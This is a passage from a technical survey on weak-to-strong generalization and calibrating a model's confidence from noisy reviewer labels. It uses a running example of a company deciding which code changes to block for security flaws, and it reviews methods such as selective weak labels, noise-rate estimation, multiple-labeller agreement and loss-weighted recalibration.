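Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that converges to the right answer. It learns the concepts from the strong model's original data, learns their weights from the weak labels and then matches the two. This works only if the data distinguish the concepts and the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to the correct version than to any other concept. A reviewer whose idea of careful work looks like hurried work would violate the second condition. The researchers say the procedure may be impractical for real tasks.

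They tried a simplified version on a small task, teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona with labels from four smaller models. Training on the weak labels lowered its accuracy. Refinement kept the accuracy but did not fully transfer the persona, while the simplified procedure did both. The scores covered the content and style of the answers, so they do not show whether any method gave better probabilities.

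### Using weak labels only where the student needs them

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trains the strong model on its own answers to questions it probably knows. A classifier is trained to estimate the probability that the model's answer is right. If the estimate is above 0.8, the model's answer becomes the training label. Below that, the method uses the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

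The classifier was trained by having the model answer questions from the ARC science benchmark and comparing its answers with the true ones. The method therefore needs clean labels from another task, though none from the target task. The next table gives the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student on three sets of yes-or-no questions.

| Supervisor | Questions | Ordinary weak training | Best rival method | Selective method | Trained on true labels |
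|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 65.9% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 80.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 81.4% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Part of the gain may come from the extra clean labels. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, the selective method gained about 2.5 percentage points over ordinary weak training on each dataset. When Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but did not use it to choose labels, the gains were still 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA.

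The classifier also transferred unevenly. Its score measures how well it ranked questions the model knew above those it did not, with 50% being chance. After training on ARC, it scored 89% on SciQ but 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. On such problems, it gives no useful guidance on when to trust the student over the supervisor.

If a company trained the classifier on its reviewer's verdicts instead, the classifier would again learn only how often the student agrees with the reviewer. On the encryption changes, a student that is right 95% of the time would agree with the reviewer only 14% of the time. The classifier would therefore classify the student as not knowing the answer, and the method would fall back on the reviewer's mistaken label.

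### Accuracy results and probability results

Most of this evidence concerns which answer a student gives, and only some of it concerns the probability attached to that answer.

| Work | Evidence on accuracy | Evidence on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Olmin and Lindsten | Symmetric noise preserves the best answer | The noisy posterior is not calibrated to clean labels |
| Burns and colleagues | Students often beat their supervisors | Weak labels were typically well calibrated, with no such result for students |
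| Yao and colleagues | Better teachers gave better students | ECE on true labels, averaged over all cases |
| Somerstep and colleagues | Weak training and refinement leave errors | An idealised procedure recovers the right distribution under strong conditions |
| Lang and colleagues | Selective use of weak labels helps | None for the student's answers |

Even a low ECE on true labels does not justify a particular cutoff. Suppose a student gives 90% of changes a 0.01 confidence of being harmful, but 5% of those changes are harmful. If the student is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, which is better than GPT-2-Base's. But if a company passed every change scored 0.01 in order to let through at most one harmful change in a hundred, it would let through five in a hundred.

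## Finding the missing threshold with extra information

When the noisy labels don't determine a threshold, the company needs information from another source. True answers for a small sample of changes are the best place to start, because they require the fewest assumptions. If true answers are too scarce, the company can use a limit on the reviewer's error rate, an estimate of that rate, or extra verdicts on the same changes.

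| Option | What it assumes | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of true answers | The noise keeps the order, and the sample resembles the changes to be decided | The share of harmful changes falls as confidence rises |
| Put a limit on the flip rate | The limit holds for every kind of change | Second verdicts differ from first ones too often |
| Estimate the error rates from the noisy labels | The rates are the same for every change, and some changes are certain | The estimates differ between kinds of change |
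| Collect several verdicts per change | Reviewers err independently once the true answer is fixed | The pattern of agreement doesn't fit the model |

### Checking a sample of true answers

If the noise preserves the order, the changes with p above 0.9 are exactly those with q above some cutoff. The company then only has to find that cutoff and doesn't need to know p for individual changes.

To find the missing threshold, the company groups recent changes into bands by the student's confidence. It draws changes at random from a band and has specialists determine whether each is harmful, giving them access to the whole repository and time to attempt an attack. The share found harmful is an estimate of the average p in that band. The threshold for 0.9 is the confidence at which this share crosses 90%.

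With 15 bands, the company needs to check only four if it starts in the middle and halves the remaining range each time. With 100 checks per band, a share near 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This is often precise enough, because a mistake close to the cutoff does little harm. If a miss has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, passing a change with p = 0.12 has an average loss only 0.2 higher than flagging it.

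A company that already has a cutoff in mind may only want evidence that the error rate above it is low. Suppose it blocks every change above the cutoff and wants fewer than 5% of the blocked changes to be harmless. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of drawing n blocked changes at random and finding none that were harmless would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 checks without an error support a rate below 5% at 95% confidence. For a rate below 1%, the company needs 299 checks without an error.

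| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company should choose a column before it starts. If it checks 59 changes, finds an error and then extends the sample, a bad cutoff is more likely to pass. Many good students also fail with the smallest sample. A student with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 checks, but an 87% chance of making at most two in 124.

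Testing several cutoffs also makes it more likely that a bad one will pass. One remedy is to fix the order of the tests in advance, begin with the strictest cutoff and stop at the first failure. The chance of accepting any bad cutoff then stays at 5% or less.

These sample sizes apply to the average error above a cutoff, which can be low even if the student is often wrong just above the cutoff. A target for the average error requires a random sample of everything above the cutoff, while a cutoff based on costs, including the cost of abstaining, requires a sample from a narrow band around it.

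The specialists can be wrong too. If they miss 30% of harmful changes, finding no flaws in 59 passed changes supports a harmful rate below about 7%, not 5%. The company would need to check 85 passed changes and find no flaws to support a rate below 5%.

A random sample can also miss a small group in which the student is badly wrong. If changes with the unsafe encryption setting make up 2% of a band, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing none. The company should therefore take a separate sample of each kind of change it suspects the reviewer misjudges. If two kinds have the same confidence but clearly different shares of harmful changes, they need separate cutoffs.

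This approach requires more checks as the limit gets lower. To support a rate below one harmful change in a thousand, the company would need 2,995 checks that find no harmful changes.

### Putting a limit on the flip rate

Under symmetric noise, the right cutoff on q for a threshold t is t + f(1 − 2t). For t = 0.9, this is 0.9 − 0.8f. If the company knows that f is at most 0.05, the cutoff lies between 0.86 and 0.90. The company can then block changes with q above 0.90 and leave those below 0.86 unblocked, so only the changes in between are undecided. This works even if f varies between changes, as long as it never exceeds 0.05. Without a limit on f, all changes with q between 0.5 and 0.9 would be undecided.

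| Threshold on p | Undecided q if f is at most 0.05 | At most 0.1 | At most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.059 | 0.01 to 0.108 | 0.01 to 0.206 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.90 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

A narrow range of q can still contain most of the changes. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes, every perfectly safe change has q = 0.05. For a company with a threshold of 0.01, nearly all changes would then fall in the undecided range, even though that range is only about 0.05 wide.

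The company can get an upper limit on the reviewer's error rates by giving the reviewer changes with known answers. If the reviewer makes no mistakes on 59 harmful and 59 harmless changes of one kind, each error rate for that kind is below 5% at 95% confidence. With these limits, the company no longer has to assume the two rates are equal. The cutoff for p = 0.9 then lies between 0.855 and 0.905, a range barely wider than before.

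The limit has to hold for each kind of change, not only on average, and second verdicts can show where it fails. Under symmetric noise with independent mistakes, two verdicts on the same change differ with probability 2f(1 − f), whatever p is. At f = 0.05 this is 9.5%, so a clearly higher rate of disagreement on any kind of change contradicts the limit. In the SecDrift study, the two reviewers disagreed on about 17% of programs. A low rate of disagreement doesn't confirm the limit, because reviewers can make the same mistake.

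### Estimating the error rates from certain cases

If the noise is class-conditional, the company can try to estimate the miss rate a and the false-alarm rate b from the noisy labels themselves. The usual method relies on anchor points, which are cases certain to belong to one class. A change that is certainly harmful has p = 1, so its noisy posterior is 1 − a. A change that is certainly harmless has q = b. For a reviewer who misses 30% of harmful changes and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, q runs from 0.05 to 0.70. If the data contain both kinds of anchor point, these are the lowest and highest values of q, and rescaling gives the clean posterior:

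p = (q − lowest q) / (highest q − lowest q)

The company doesn't know which changes are anchor points, so it assumes that the changes with the most extreme values of q have p = 0 or p = 1. If the riskiest kind of change has p = 0.9, the highest q is 0.635 instead of 0.70. The company then overestimates the miss rate at 36.5% and sets its cutoff for p = 0.9 at about 0.58. That cutoff corresponds to p = 0.81, so the company blocks some changes it should allow.

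Blanchard and colleagues showed that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. They call two distributions mutually irreducible if neither is a mixture that includes the other. The condition fails if, say, a fifth of harmful changes look exactly like a random selection of harmless ones. It doesn't require any change to be certainly harmful or certainly harmless, but some changes must come arbitrarily close to each.

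The condition can fail even for simple distributions. Suppose each class follows a bell curve on some measurement, and the two curves have different centres. The condition holds if the curves are equally wide, but fails if the harmful curve is twice as wide as the harmless one. In the second case, if the centres are two standard deviations of the narrower curve apart, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues implies that a copy of the harmless curve makes up 26% of the harmful one. At six standard deviations the share is only about 0.1%, so the failure hardly matters.

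In code review, well-hidden flaws are the obvious threat to this condition. Suppose a reviewer correctly labels 900 harmless and 100 harmful changes, but 20 of the harmful ones look just like the harmless ones. Among the 920 ordinary-looking changes, q is then 20/920, or about 0.022. If we assume irreducibility, we take this value as the false-alarm rate, dismiss all 20 correct warnings as mistakes and conclude that the 920 changes are safe. A company that allows one harmful change in a hundred would then accept these changes, even though the share of harmful ones is more than twice its limit.

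Blanchard and colleagues prove that, provided the two recorded classes differ, exactly one explanation of the noisy data satisfies irreducibility. That explanation has the largest total noise, measured by adding the shares of wrong labels in the two recorded classes. Assuming irreducibility is therefore the opposite extreme from assuming a perfect reviewer, who makes no labeling errors. They defend the choice by proving that any method must select this explanation if it handles every pair of distributions, treats the classes alike and behaves stably when the noise changes slightly. This is a reason to prefer irreducibility as a convention, but it isn't evidence that a company's own changes satisfy the condition.

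### Estimating from a group of confident cases

Even if anchor points exist, the estimate depends on the student's confidence at a single extreme case, where that confidence may be inaccurate. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, point out that such an estimate improves slowly. If q depends on ten inputs and we know only that it changes at a limited rate, halving the worst-case error at one point takes about 4,000 times as much data.

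They use a group of cases instead. The transition matrix in their title lists the probability of each recorded label for each true class, so with two classes it amounts to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. To estimate the miss rate, the method works as follows:

1. Split the noisy labels into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a model to score how likely the reviewer is to record "harmful".
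3. Rank the second half by this score. Among all top groups above a minimum size, choose the one with the highest share of "harmful" labels.
4. Take the share of "harmless" labels in that group as the miss rate.

Repeating the same steps with the labels swapped gives the false-alarm rate. The method requires only an accurate ranking near the top, which is easier to learn than accurate probabilities.

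For a group chosen without looking at the labels used in the final count, de Juan and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

C(R + ε) + √(2 ln(k/δ)/m)

Here m is the number of cases in the group and k is the number of classes. R is the smallest share of wrong-class cases that any group of the required size could contain, and ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one. With two classes, C is 2/(1 − a − b).

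For the reviewer who misses 30% and falsely flags 5%, C is about 3.1. If the best group is still 2% harmless and the method finds it, the first term is about 6 percentage points. Collecting more data does not reduce this term. With 10,000 cases in the group, the second term adds 2.7 points at 95% confidence. The bound is cautious, since a group that is 2% harmless would shift the estimate by only 1.3 points.

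The four-step version has a much weaker guarantee, because it uses the same labels to choose the group and to count. For a group of 10,000 from a second half of 100,000, the random part of its bound exceeds 1, so the bound rules out nothing. A second version trains a separate classifier for each of several penalties for rejecting a case. With 20 penalties, the random part is about 3.7 points for a group of the same size.

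de Juan and colleagues tested both versions on four public datasets with artificial class-conditional noise. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimated matrix, with random forests for the letters and neural networks for the digits.

| Data and noise | Anchor points | Ranking version | Cost version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 20% spread over all other classes | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
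| Digits, 20% spread over all other classes | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Letters, 45% moved to one other class | 0.046 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Digits, 45% moved to one other class | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

These errors look small partly because most entries of a large matrix are close to zero. With 26 letters and 20% noise, an estimate that assumed no labelling errors would have an average error of about 0.015, if the average covers every entry. On satellite images with the heavier noise, anchor points did slightly better than both new versions when all three used random forests. De Juan and colleagues also warn that the method may work poorly when one class is rare, and harmful changes are rare.

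They suggest checking the estimate by plotting the share recorded as "harmful" against the size of the group. As the group grows, the share should fluctuate, then level off near 1 − a, and finally drop as harmless changes enter. If it never levels off, the company shouldn't trust the estimate. But a level stretch shows only that q is constant there. A large set of similar changes with p = 0.9 would produce a level stretch at 0.635, and the method would overestimate the miss rate just as the anchor-point method does.

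### Why certain cases understate monotone noise

Both methods estimate the reviewer's error rate from the clearest cases. If the reviewer makes more mistakes on doubtful changes (the monotone noise assumption), this estimate is too low for changes near a cutoff.

Suppose the flip rate is 2% on changes that are certain (p = 0 or 1), rises steadily to 15% at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and reaches 20% in the middle. The company estimates 2% from those certain changes and lowers its cutoff for p = 0.9 from 0.90 to 0.884, when it should be 0.78. As a result, it blocks only changes with p above about 0.955. For a threshold of 0.1, it raises the cutoff to 0.116 when it should be 0.22, so it flags changes with p as low as about 0.045.

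The correction here goes in the right direction, but only about an eighth of the way. The company can test for this problem by repeating the estimate for different kinds of change, or by checking the reviewer on difficult changes with known answers. If the reviewer does much worse on the difficult ones, a single pair of error rates won't give the right cutoff.

### Correcting confidence with several labellers

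With several verdicts on each change, the company can estimate the reviewers' error rates without cases whose correct label is certain. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses this approach to measure and correct a fixed model's calibration on clean labels when only noisy ones are available.

They start with error rates that are already known. For a reviewer with miss rate a and false-alarm rate b, let A be 1 if the reviewer records "harmful" and 0 otherwise. The corrected label is

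U = (A − b)/(1 − a − b)

For the reviewer who misses 30% of harmful changes and falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, the corrected label is about 1.46 for a "harmful" verdict and about −0.08 for a "harmless" one. These labels average 1 over truly harmful changes and 0 over truly harmless ones, although neither value is a probability. The average corrected label in a confidence band therefore estimates the true share of harmful changes in that band. If the reviewer flags 115 of 1,000 changes in a band, the estimate is (0.115 − 0.05)/0.65, or 10%.

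A company can use this to set a cutoff as it would with true answers, but it needs a larger sample to reach the same precision, about 2.7 times as many changes when the true share is 10%. The error rates also must not vary with the student's confidence among changes with the same true answer.

### Finding the error rates from agreement

If the company doesn't know the error rates, two reviewers are enough when it can also split the changes into two groups by the student's confidence. Hanada and Futami credit the idea to work by Hui and Walter in 1980 on pairs of imperfect diagnostic tests. There are six unknowns, namely two error rates for each reviewer and the share of harmful changes in each group. There are also six shares that the company can count:

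| Share of changes | Low-confidence group | High-confidence group |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer records "harmful" | 0.115 | 0.44 |
| Second reviewer records "harmful" | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Both record "harmful" | 0.0605 | 0.338 |

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the shares of harmful changes in the low and high groups, and let D be μ₁ − μ₀. For each reviewer, let δ be 1 − a − b. A reviewer's share of "harmful" verdicts is δD higher in the high group than in the low group. The differences for the two reviewers are 0.325 and 0.35, so δ₁δ₂D² = 0.325 × 0.35 = 0.11375.

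Next, compare how often both reviewers say "harmful" with how often they would if their verdicts were unrelated. In the low group the excess is 0.0605 − 0.115 × 0.17 = 0.04095, and in the high group it is 0.1092. If the reviewers err independently, the excess comes only from their shared ability to recognise harmful changes, and it equals δ₁δ₂μ(1 − μ) in each group. Dividing by 0.11375 removes the reviewers' δs:

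μ₀(1 − μ₀) = 0.36D² and μ₁(1 − μ₁) = 0.96D²

The solution with more harmful changes in the high group is μ₀ = 0.1 and μ₁ = 0.6. For the first reviewer, δ is then 0.325/0.5 = 0.65, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 30%. The second reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%.

With three reviewers, the company doesn't need to split the changes. The extra information comes from how often all three agree. Hanada and Futami use the third central moment, which is the average product of the three verdicts after subtracting each reviewer's mean. If μ is now the overall share of harmful changes, the square of this moment divided by the product of the three pairwise covariances is

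(1 − 2μ)² / [μ(1 − μ)]

This leaves two possible values, μ and 1 − μ, because swapping "harmful" and "harmless" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well. In both designs, the company therefore has to assume that at least one named reviewer flags harmful changes more often than harmless ones.

Data from two reviewers and two groups cannot test the assumptions, because six unknowns can usually fit six counts. Adding a third group gives nine counts and seven unknowns, and adding a third reviewer instead gives 14 counts and eight unknowns. If no set of error rates then fits all the counts, the reviewers' mistakes are not independent or their error rates differ between groups.

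### How well the correction worked

Hanada and Futami tested the correction on four public datasets about income, credit, mortgages and medical care. They simulated two to four reviewers, estimated the error rates from the verdicts and adjusted the models' confidence in fixed bands. The table gives the calibration error on the original labels, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Before adjustment | Adjusted to the average verdict | Adjusted to corrected labels |
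|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Adjusting a model to match its reviewers' average verdict made it worse on three of the four datasets. A majority vote has a similar bias. If three independent reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes, their majority vote still misses about 22%, no matter how many changes they review.

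The corrected labels did not help every method. On MEPS, using them to fit temperature scaling, which applies a single adjustment to the model's confidence, raised the error from 10.7 to 12.1. The simulated reviewers were also designed to satisfy the assumptions.

Hanada and Futami tested both methods on real labelling errors using CIFAR-10N, in which three people labelled each image, with the classes reduced to animals and vehicles. Adjusting to the average human verdict lowered the calibration error measured against that verdict from 2.8 to 0.45 points, while the corrected method raised it to 4.3. When calibration was measured against the reference labels, however, the corrected method improved it and adjusting to the average verdict made it worse. Someone who scored the two methods against the average verdict would have chosen the wrong one. Scoring them with corrected labels, which also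 needs only the human verdicts, gave errors close to those measured against the reference labels and identified the better method.

### When labellers share their mistakes

Estimating the error rates requires conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If reviewers tend to get the same cases wrong, they agree more often than they would if their mistakes were independent, and the method counts the extra agreement as evidence of accuracy.

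Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are harmful, and 50 of those contain a kind of flaw that none of three reviewers ever notices. The reviewers label everything else correctly, so all three flag the same 50 changes. The method then estimates that 5% of changes are harmful and that the reviewers make no mistakes. In fact, 50 of the 950 changes they passed, about 5%, are harmful.

Adding reviewers or confidence groups would not reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share, because perfect agreement fits the model perfectly. To find it, the company needs someone with different training or another kind of evidence, such as security incidents. Several AI reviewers built on the same underlying model would be a poor substitute for several people if those AI reviewers all overlook the same flaws.

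Shared mistakes do less harm if the company already knows each reviewer's error rates from a clean check. Hanada and Futami prove that the corrected labels then have the right average even if the reviewers' errors aren't independent. The error rates must still be the same at every level of confidence. That condition fails if the student learned from the same reviewers and gives low confidence to the flaws they overlooked.

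### Down-weighting suspect labels

Some methods try to avoid estimating the noise. *LWCAL* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recalibrates a model on noisy labels but gives less weight to labels that contradict the model. It calculates the log loss of each recorded label under the model's probability, then converts that loss to a weight between 0.05 and 1 that falls as the loss rises above the median. Finally, it fits a non-decreasing curve to the weighted labels to map the old confidence to a new one.

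On nine small datasets with 10% to 40% of labels flipped, this lowered the average calibration error on clean labels from 0.188 to 0.113. The same kind of curve fitted to clean labels reached 0.057. The gain depended on the amount of noise:

| Labels flipped | Original model | Ordinary curve | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 |
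| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 |

The results also depended on the kind of noise. Under symmetric noise, the error fell from 0.191 to 0.080. When the noise mostly turned positives into negatives, the error fell only from 0.185 to 0.146, and the log loss got worse. A second version moves back towards the original confidence when more than about 29% of the labels contradict the model.

LWCal needs no noise rate because it assumes that a label which strongly contradicts the model is probably wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a label could instead be correct and the case hard. Suppose the labels are perfect, the model gives a group of changes a confidence of 0.9, and 80% of them are harmful. The correct "harmless" labels on the other 20% contradict the model, so they might get the minimum weight of 0.05 while the "harmful" labels get about 0.65. The weighted share of harmful changes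 is then 98%, so a company that blocks changes above 0.9 would block the whole group, although the true share is only 80%.

In effect, the method assumes that changes are clear-cut and treats contradictions as labelling errors. This is probably nearly true for several of the test datasets, such as those of handwritten digits and wine types. LWCal made calibration worse on one synthetic dataset with many weak inputs. Liu and colleagues left results with clean labels out of their main averages, so the averages don't show how much harm the method does when the contradicting labels are right.

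Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, explicitly estimates how noisy labels relate to clean ones and uses that relation to correct the calibration. He finds that calibration methods are more sensitive to label noise than training is. His approach requires a noise model, which the company can at least compare with a clean check. LWCal's assumption is harder to examine because it is built into the weights.

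### When nobody can supply clean answers

Sometimes people can determine the correct label for only some cases, or can confirm only one of the two labels. A working attack proves that a change is harmful, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it is safe. If specialists build working attacks on 20 of 100 randomly chosen changes in a band, the company can be 95% confident that at least 14% of the band is harmful, which is enough to flag the band at a threshold of 10%. If they build none, the company still has no upper limit on the risk, which it needs before it can pass changes unread.

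The company can plant flaws to get harmful changes with known answers, but the resulting miss rate applies only to flaws that people know how to plant. It can also check the reviewer on naturally occurring changes whose correct labels specialists can determine. These are likely to be the easier changes, so the check understates the flip rate on the rest, for the same reason that anchor points understate monotone noise.

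If the company is willing to assume symmetric noise, it can still calculate how wrong the reviewer would have to be for a decision to change. For a threshold t below one half and a noisy posterior q between t and one half, that flip rate is

(q − t)/(1 − 2t)

With a threshold of 0.1, the break-even reviewer error rate is about 6% for q = 0.15, 12.5% for q = 0.2 and 25% for q = 0.3. A company that is confident its reviewer errs on between 5% and 20% of such changes should flag those with q = 0.3, but it can't decide about those with q = 0.15 or 0.2.

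This calculation helps only if someone can estimate the reviewer's flip rate. If no person understands the code well enough to check it, we may not even know whether the rate is below one half.
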